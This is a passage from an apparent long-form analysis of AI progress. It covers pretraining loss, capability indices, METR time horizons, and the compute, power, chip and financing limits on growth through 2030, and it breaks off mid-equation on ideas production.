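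Another explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while it kept finding research improvements and acquiring chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated ideas, and then used its spare compute for larger and larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be long enough, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months.

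If gw is right, neither of METR's two slopes is a good guide to the future. The slow one leaves out discoveries that OpenAI had made but not yet used, and the fast one counts two years of discoveries as if they had come in a few months. The average over the whole period would be a better guide. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the slow rate and a quarter of the fast one.

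Anthropic's curve gives the catch-up explanation some support. A company that had never stalled would have less catching up to do, so its curve should bend less. METR notes that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, and thinks this may explain part of the difference between the two bends. Catching up and AI assistance could both have contributed. If catching up is the main cause, the fall in OpenAI's loss should slow in 2027 once the company has used its backlog of ideas and spare compute, whereas it should continue or speed up if the main cause is AI assistance.

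The bend could also be partly an artifact of the measurement. Toby Ord has raised this possibility, and Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it could be true, since OpenAI admits that its sample of held-out code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token would contain more to predict, and a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement that barely shows on the chart. A correction would make the years before 2026 look better and the bend look smaller, but the recent fall would remain.

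Ord also points out that newer models train on more code, so they may have improved at predicting code more than at anything else. Ivanov tested a version of this worry on 19 reasoning models with published parameters, measuring their base models' loss on web pages, code and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses were strongly correlated, and the link between loss and capability barely changed depending on which was used. That makes a bend confined to code less likely, although the test did not include OpenAI's models.

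The catch-up explanation seems the most natural for a company that is known to have stalled. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Progress in pretraining later resumed, though anyone looking only at that record in late 2025 could reasonably have concluded that it had reached its limit. Two or three years of little progress is therefore weak evidence that a method has reached its limit, especially when its developers are having practical problems with it.

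### The same loss with different abilities

OpenAI's models improved a great deal while its loss was nearly flat. The table lists the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), both as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
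| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses differed by 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The difference came mostly from reinforcement learning. The same thing happened at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

The table can't show how far such gains would go with pretraining frozen. GPT-6.2 Astra gained another 27 points over o3, but the loss also fell by 0.141 while reinforcement learning continued. Ivanov found that open models improve about half as fast when the loss is held fixed, but this finding covers only 18 months of releases, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies.

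### Capability indices

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because models soon go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale so that researchers can compare models across a longer period. In its basic form, the index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

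1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results jointly. GPT-4 and a 2026 model may have no useful test in common, but they can be compared through other models that have results on both GPT-4's older tests and the 2026 model's newer ones. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of 80.

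Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra the top score, 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 in October, level with Gemini 4 Argon. Fable 5.1's two scores differ by two points, which suggests that a gap of a point or two between models means little. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified estimates of the uncertainty. Anthropic's internal scores, which are on a somewhat different scale, are 174.6 for Fable 5.1 and 186.3 for the company's strongest internal model.

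Epoch AI estimates the frontier trend at 16.6 points a year, a figure Ivanov cites. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that frontier progress has sped up only once, by a factor of about two, when reasoning models arrived in 2024. OpenAI's models caused that speed-up, and Anthropic's showed no similar one until late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic's recent acceleration may just be the result of adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, and AI help with research may have contributed little.

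The speed-up does not appear on every test. WeirdML V2 asks models to write machine learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI found that a single straight line best fit an index based on this test over the whole period. It suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on work under such tight limits. If so, some of the acceleration elsewhere depends on letting models use tools and make many attempts.

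METR expected the faster fall in OpenAI's loss to show up in capability scores, because loss probably tracks at least some aspects of intelligence. But neither ECI nor METR's own index bends in early 2026. Three METR researchers offered an explanation in a December 5 note, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll, they think models also differ in how much they benefit from generating more tokens. When models improve at this, their benchmark scores rise even if the loss hardly changes, because both indices let them use as many output tokens as are useful.

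The scores in the table fit this idea. The score rose by about 24 points a year between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, although the loss did not fall, and by about 17 points a year between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the loss fell quickly. Progress in reasoning may have slowed just as progress in pretraining resumed, which would keep the overall trend fairly straight. The note's explanation is still a hypothesis, and there is a more mundane one. dprkay, who redrew METR's charts of Anthropic's models in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), suspects that indices like ECI tend to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

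ECI also becomes less precise at the top of its scale. Under the formula, going from 98% to 99% on a benchmark counts as much as going from 50% to 67%. But if 2% of the answer key is wrong, nobody can measure the difference between 98% and 99%. The index constantly needs new benchmarks that are hard and sound, which are difficult to make. When Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in the autumn of 2026, it verified one, found three flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge the other four.

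### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has a more concrete unit than ECI. People with the right skills attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A 12-hour horizon means much less than the ability to work unsupervised for 12 hours. If β were 1, a model with that horizon would complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. It would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about seven minutes or less.

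According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 had three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had about 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling every three and a half months. *METR Time Horizons* gives the same doubling time for models released in 2025, half of METR's original estimate of seven months.

METR's measurements are less reliable at longer horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* examined an earlier set of 170 tasks and found that 66 took people no more than 30 seconds and only seven took at least eight hours. Most of the others came from a collection called HCAST, about a third of which had public solutions that models may have seen in training. METR (2026) acknowledged in March that models were outgrowing its tasks and that the results had become more sensitive to choices in the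 analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

The growth rate is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. METR had only a few successful human attempts at some tasks and none at others, so it had to estimate the times. A plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, and including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect it. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

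Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons with 228 tasks and 26 AI models, without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose almost linearly with the logarithm. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range quickly, which made progress in those years look faster than it was. But their horizons have kept growing at a similar or faster pace on the harder tasks, so this can't explain the whole trend.

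METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A task that takes a person a month is expensive to test even once, and people may be unwilling to do one that takes a year. The method will probably stop working long before AI can do everything that people do.

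### Where AI surpasses the best people

The strongest evidence of superhuman ability comes from mathematics. Techkoll reported in December 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. According to the conjecture, any smooth four-dimensional shape that can be stretched and bent into a sphere can also be turned into one without creating creases. Many of the best mathematicians had failed to settle the question, which makes it a much harder test than any exam.

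GPT-6 Astra also stands out more in mathematics than in programming. Lee gives it a record 170 on the mathematics version of ECI, but 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

An AI proof that depended on a new concept would be evidence against the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human writing can't form concepts of their own. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that mathematics is special because each new idea builds on precise definitions that people have already written down.

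Mathematics is also unusually suitable for AI because computers can check proofs, as they can check much of programming. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of its results in speeding up the training of a small language model. Games have clear results too, and Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

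### Where it is still unreliable

Progress is less impressive where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI ran a similar experiment, giving six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. It concluded that the models could not yet replace its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI and METR are small organizations doing unusual work, and their own staff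 judged the results, so these tests are weak evidence about most occupations. But they show that a model can lead on benchmarks and still not be good enough at jobs its developers have not trained it for.

Small failure rates add up in long jobs. If a job has 100 steps, each with a 97% chance of success, and nobody catches the mistakes, the whole job succeeds only about 5% of the time. In practice, models can check their work and correct many errors, which is one reason their time horizons have grown.

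Superhuman AI has to match people at virtually all tasks, so these weaknesses matter as much as the successes in mathematics. Occasional errors don't look like a fixed limit, since models can learn to catch more of them. Judgment is a greater concern, because nobody has an easy way to check it. The record covers only a few years of attempts to train models for work that requires judgment, which is too short to tell whether progress there is slow or has a limit.

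### Which kind of spending bought the progress?

OpenAI and Anthropic plotted their models' losses against dates. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would show whether larger runs or better methods produced the improvement. Even that chart would leave out the large amount of compute that companies use on research runs that never become products.

The size of Anthropic's final training runs can be a misleading guide to its total spending on compute. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many with far less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single run. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. But he also calls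 compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. Flat spending on final runs therefore doesn't imply flat spending overall, and Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year.

The number of researchers has grown as well. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's capabilities team grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year, and notes that spending on AI tools per researcher has also risen, as has the share of training compute used for reinforcement learning. When several inputs grow together for years, no one can tell from the record how much each contributed.

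Suppose ECI rises by a points for every tenfold increase in compute and by b points for every tenfold increase in research staff. If compute quadruples and staff doubles each year, the yearly gain is about 0.6a + 0.3b. Many pairs of a and b fit the observed gain of 16.6 points a year, but they imply very different gains if compute stopped growing while staff kept doubling.

| Points per tenfold compute (a) | Points per tenfold staff (b) | Yearly gain now | Yearly gain if compute stops growing |
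|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0 | 16.6 | 0 |
| 14 | 28 | 16.6 | 8.3 |
| 0 | 55 | 16.6 | 16.6 |

In real research, the inputs depend on each other, so a new researcher with no compute for experiments may contribute very little. Adding terms for better data and AI assistance would create more ways to fit the same 16.6 points.

OpenAI's long stall in pretraining is a partial exception, because one input stopped improving while the others grew. This is good evidence that progress can continue for a few years after one method stalls. But OpenAI's overall budget grew rapidly throughout, and reinforcement learning had started at such a small scale that large increases were cheap.

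The record is also selective. Companies release and measure the models that worked, so failed training runs are usually missing from it. And it covers only a period when the leading companies' budgets grew several-fold a year. Researchers can't yet tell what constant spending would achieve, because no leading company has kept its budget flat for several years.

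## Studies of supply and finance: how long can compute keep growing?

AI budgets grew quickly throughout the years when frontier models improved so much. How much longer they can grow depends on chip factories, power stations and funders. Epoch AI has made many of the public estimates from company accounts, satellite images and building permits.

### How fast compute is growing

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

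Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents, named after the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3. Most companies don't publish the number of chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates it. For Nvidia, the largest seller, its *Methodology* takes quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits this among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and divides by an estimated price for each. This gave totals of 4.3 million chips of the H100's generation and 2.54 million of the next one, Blackwell, by October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive put the totals at 4 million and 3 million, so the estimates were about 8% too high and 15% too low. Errors of that size have little effect on a growth rate of 2.5× a year.

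Computing power at the largest single data center has grown faster. Epoch AI found that this record rose 3.3× a year from August 2024, doubling every seven months. The group estimated most sites' computing power from their electrical capacity and the efficiency of their owners' usual chips. The trend is based on only ten record-holders, and when the researchers randomly varied the data within plausible errors, most of the estimated growth rates fell between 2.3× and 5.1× a year.

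Spending on compute at the leading companies has grown about as fast or faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI bases its figure of 4× a year for Anthropic on these costs. Its figure for OpenAI is 3×. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it rents had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the last figure to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Dividing OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending in 2025 by plausible hourly prices gives a similar number.

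OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the industry only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Together, they probably used 15% to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, their share reaches about 80% within five years. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold each year, they reach that share in about three years. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the chip industry's output, however much they are willing to spend.

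### The limits for 2030

In August 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI published a study of whether the compute used in training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The team estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
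|---|---|
| Power at one campus, 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power from a network of US data centers, 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computation (the "latency wall") | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The team concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible. Power would probably limit larger runs first, followed by chip production. The team did not try to determine whether any company would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

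The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP late in 2029, so the target is still within reach. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP each, and companies now have many other uses for compute, including reinforcement learning and experiments. The largest run may fall behind the old trend because no company wants to do one that large.

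### Power and construction

Sevilla's team estimated the power needed for the 2030 training run from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training used 4 × 10^25 FLOP and about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Chips should be four times as energy-efficient by then, 8-bit arithmetic should double the efficiency again, and the run could last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

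The team then estimated how much power one company could get. US data centers had about 40 GW of capacity, and growth of 15% a year would bring this to 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary internet services would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one run, it would have 8 GW, slightly more than the run would need. In 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the largest run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. Even 16 GW would be a little over 1% of installed US generating capacity.

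Companies have since made larger plans than the 2024 study assumed. OpenAI expects to have at least about 10 GW in 2027, so it may pass the 8 GW mark three years early. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power use of AI computing worldwide at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's. The campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW of capacity and cost about $35 billion.

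Electricity is fairly cheap compared with the chips that use it. Sevilla's team expected power plants and fuel to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. But electricity can take years to obtain. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, but new power plants in the United States have recently waited five years on average for a grid connection, and transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete.

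Local opposition is growing too. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. Developers can build elsewhere, including abroad. Epoch AI's list of projects includes a site for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates, with planned computing power equivalent to two million H100 chips. Opposition on its current scale would slow the growth of compute but is unlikely to stop it, unless it spreads to most of the places with enough power.

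Larger projects also take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI estimated these lead times using spending figures from mid-2025. A company can rent up to $30 million of computing power almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and a $3 billion data center takes one or two years. At $300 billion, the world would need new cutting-edge chip factories, which take four or five years. Each tenfold increase in project size therefore adds about a year. Investors want to see returns from one project before they pay for a much larger one, so longer lead times slow the growth of spending. Epoch AI's best guess was that a trillion-dollar computing cluster would come in about 2035 instead of 2030.

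The evidence since then is mixed. Epoch AI based that forecast on growth of 2.2× a year in OpenAI's compute spending, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* says OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Some projects have also moved faster than expected. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. On the other hand, no data center will have much more capacity than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and longer lead times would produce this kind of pause, lasting a year or more. If lead times do get longer, growth will slow gradually, well before the money runs out.

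### Chips and memory

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company could get at most a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million by 2030. Sevilla's team expected output of AI processors to grow by 30% to 100% a year. The main bottlenecks they saw were advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Making the processors was less of a problem, because H100s took up only about 5% of the most suitable production capacity at the manufacturer TSMC in 2024. If TSMC used all its advanced capacity for AI chips, the largest possible run would be about ten times larger.

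Sales have been well ahead of what the 2030 run requires. Customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including about 13 million in that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027. Even if sales stayed at 13 million a year, the total would be about 85 million by the end of 2030.

Memory is now the scarcer part. It makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of all available memory capacity, which has raised the prices of phones and computers. If memory prices doubled, the components of an AI chip would cost 63% more. Nvidia's gross margin on AI chips is around 75%, so it could absorb much of that increase, but doing so wouldn't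 add to the supply of memory. The shortage will probably last until manufacturers finish new factories. It could slow the growth of compute for several years, but there is no reason to think it is permanent.

### The latency wall

More chips speed up training only if they have enough work to do at the same time. A language model's many layers have to run in order, and a second pass then goes through them in reverse to calculate how to adjust the parameters. To keep thousands of chips busy, developers process a large batch of tokens at once and adjust the parameters once per batch. Beyond a certain batch size, adding more tokens improves each adjustment very little. A larger run then needs more adjustments, one after another, and each takes some minimum time however many chips the developer buys.

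In an example from Sevilla's team, data centers across the United States train one model together. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber, and each adjustment to the model requires two trips, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million adjustments. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the model could train on more than 10^16 tokens, enough for a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Delays between chips inside a data center could lower this limit to perhaps 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

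Even that is about 6,000 times the compute used for Grok 4. If the compute used for the largest run reached 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 and kept growing fourfold a year, it would hit the latency wall between about 2032 and 2035. Faster connections or methods that work with larger batches could raise the limit. So could a longer run, though its hardware and methods might be badly out of date by the end.

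### How far chips can improve

If spending stops growing, further growth in compute depends on better chips. An H100 chip draws 700 watts and can do about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so each operation takes about 0.7 trillionths of a joule. The energy efficiency of chips used for AI improved by about 1.28× a year from 2010 to 2024. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that chips made with CMOS, the technology behind nearly all present chips, could become about 200 times more efficient. The estimate is based on the least energy needed to switch transistors and send signals along wires, plus the energy that leaks away. At 1.28× a year, a 200-fold improvement would take a little over 21 years.

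A 200-fold gain in efficiency and ten times as much electricity for AI would together allow 2,000 times as much computing. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, that would cut the reducible loss to about a quarter. Any further improvement would have to come from better algorithms or a different kind of chip.

Moving data also takes energy and time. The processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and fetching a number from a distant memory chip can take far more energy than the calculation itself. Large training runs also have to send data between buildings. Sevilla's team calculated that sending one set of adjustments to the parameters of a 16-trillion-parameter model through a single modern network switch would take about five seconds. Using many switches at once could bring this below a tenth of a second. Developers can therefore solve the problem between buildings by buying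 more switches, but the problem is harder to solve inside a chip, where there is little room for more wires.

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, used such limits to argue that general AI won't happen at all. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he wrote that chips' performance per dollar had stopped improving much around 2018. Since then, he argued, most gains had come from changes that can be made only once, such as arithmetic with fewer bits and special circuits for multiplying matrices. Steady gains in ability take exponentially more compute. If chips no longer get much cheaper, spending has to grow exponentially, and Dettmers thought this could go on for only one or two more years. He also argued that general AI would have to do physical work, which requires data that are expensive to collect.

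The speedup from using fewer bits per number is limited. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles an H100's speed, and newer chips can use 4. Developers can then halve the bit count only twice more before reaching a single bit, and models may start to perform poorly before then.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied that developers are far from fully using the hardware they already have. Some recent training runs had used only about a fifth of their chips' peak speed, and the models available at the time had been trained on older, smaller clusters than those then under construction. Developers have also become better at using chips to run models. Over the past year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold by Epoch AI's estimate, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

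Chips also continue to offer more performance per dollar. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's GB300 offered about 2.3 times as much performance per dollar at the end of 2025 as the H100 and H200. Much of what buyers pay is profit, so competition could lower prices too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and the company's chief executive said it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. If competition brought the price down to $15,000, the same budget would buy at least twice as many chips without any technical progress. That gain too could happen only once, but it would let compute grow for longer on a flat budget.

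Dettmers is probably right that the easy gains in chip design will run out. This is a good argument against decades of exponential growth in compute, but a much weaker one for general AI being impossible, because it holds only if researchers don't find methods that need far less computing. Such methods are physically possible, since the brain runs on 20 watts, far less than a single H100 uses.

### The limit set by money

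Anthropic's spending on compute is close to $40 billion a year, and world output is about $120 trillion. If the spending keeps growing fourfold a year, it reaches 1% of world output when

40 × 4^t = 1,200

with both amounts in billions of dollars. The solution is t = ln 30 / ln 4, or about two and a half years. The table shows how the answer changes with the growth rate, ignoring growth in the economy.

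| Growth in spending, per year | Years to 1% of world output | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ×4 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| ×3 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| ×2 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| ×1.5 | 8.4 | 14 |

The industry is already close to the 1% mark. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US output. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI compute, they could keep quadrupling their compute every year only if this spending more than doubled annually, even with cheaper chips. Two doublings would bring spending to more than 3% of world output, and four to about 13%. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

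Growth at the recent rate will therefore probably end within about five years, unless AI makes the world much richer by then. Constant spending has no such limit. At about $38 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion would build about 26 GW of data centers each year. If the equipment lasted five years, AI capacity would level off at about 130 GW, more than a quarter of the average US electricity supply in 2023. After that, new equipment would only replace old equipment, and compute would grow only as fast as chips improved. If chips improved by 30% a year, the historical rate according to Epoch AI, a fixed budget would buy about 14 times as much compute after ten years and about 190 times as much after twenty. Spending a constant share of economic output would buy somewhat more, but most of the gain would still come from better chips.

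### Can the companies keep paying?

Even constant spending requires funding. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. That is only about a tenth of the industry's capital spending, although much of the new capacity serves other companies.

Anthropic's revenue now roughly covers its costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion the previous quarter, and an operating loss of $567 million. The loss included $2 billion in noncash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. At this level of revenue, Anthropic could probably maintain its current compute spending for a long time if customers stayed and prices didn't fall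 too far.

Fourfold growth is much harder to support. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, a rate that would multiply it about 4.6 times over a year, but this was down from 144% in the quarter before. The company has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualized revenue, so it can meet these commitments only if revenue keeps growing considerably.

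OpenAI is in a weaker position. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than the company had hoped. Its operating loss for the last quarter was $13.5 billion. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is about equal to its annualized revenue, so it needs outside money even to maintain its current operations. It has reportedly had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round.

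Investors are still willing to pay for companies they expect to grow. Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 when it went public in November 2026, above the expected range of $70 to $78. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. But the chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes".

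The share sale also shows how quickly exponential growth uses up money. Anthropic sold about 956 million of its own shares for roughly $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). That would pay for two years of compute at the present rate, but just over 11 months if spending quadrupled each year.

Lenders can also fund AI companies' compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom, which profits from each sale, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest, while the other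 $4.5 billion, which has no such guarantee, pays 8.5%.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. This seems right for the next year or two, because lenders accepted some of the risk without a guarantee. But the guarantees would offer less protection if demand for AI collapsed, because Broadcom would lose sales just as it had to pay Anthropic's debts, and the used chips would be worth much less as collateral.

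The largest cloud companies have financed much of the growth so far. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, which was still not enough to meet demand. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would start to exceed the cash from their operations. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to keep building at the same rate.

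A financial crash is therefore a real possibility, and it would probably end the rapid growth. But spending wouldn't necessarily fall to zero, because Anthropic's customers already pay enough to cover its present compute costs, and companies with money left could buy chips and data centers cheaply from those without. The evidence supports a constant level of spending, perhaps after a sharp fall, much better than it supports continued growth.

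### Slowing down on purpose

People could also decide to stop the spending. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). Smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A pause like this hardly interrupts spending, because most of the funding and research continues.

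A limit that applied to every company could have a much larger effect, but only if it limited the right quantity. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP per training run would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. A ceiling on pretraining loss would have allowed all of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3, which supports Lorica's case against a single speed limit.

Governments could instead limit the total compute that companies use for research and training. They would need to know where the chips were, and at least the United States and China would have to agree. The limit would also have to become stricter over time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, the limit would have to fall at the same rate to keep effective compute from growing.

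## Evidence on research effort: do ideas keep coming?

Once budgets stop growing, further progress has to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms. How much better the algorithms get depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists describe this with an ideas production function, which relates the rate of discovery to researchers' effort and to what they have already found. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a version from the economist Charles Jones to AI. In slightly different notation, it is

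dA/dt = k × A^(1−b) × E^l

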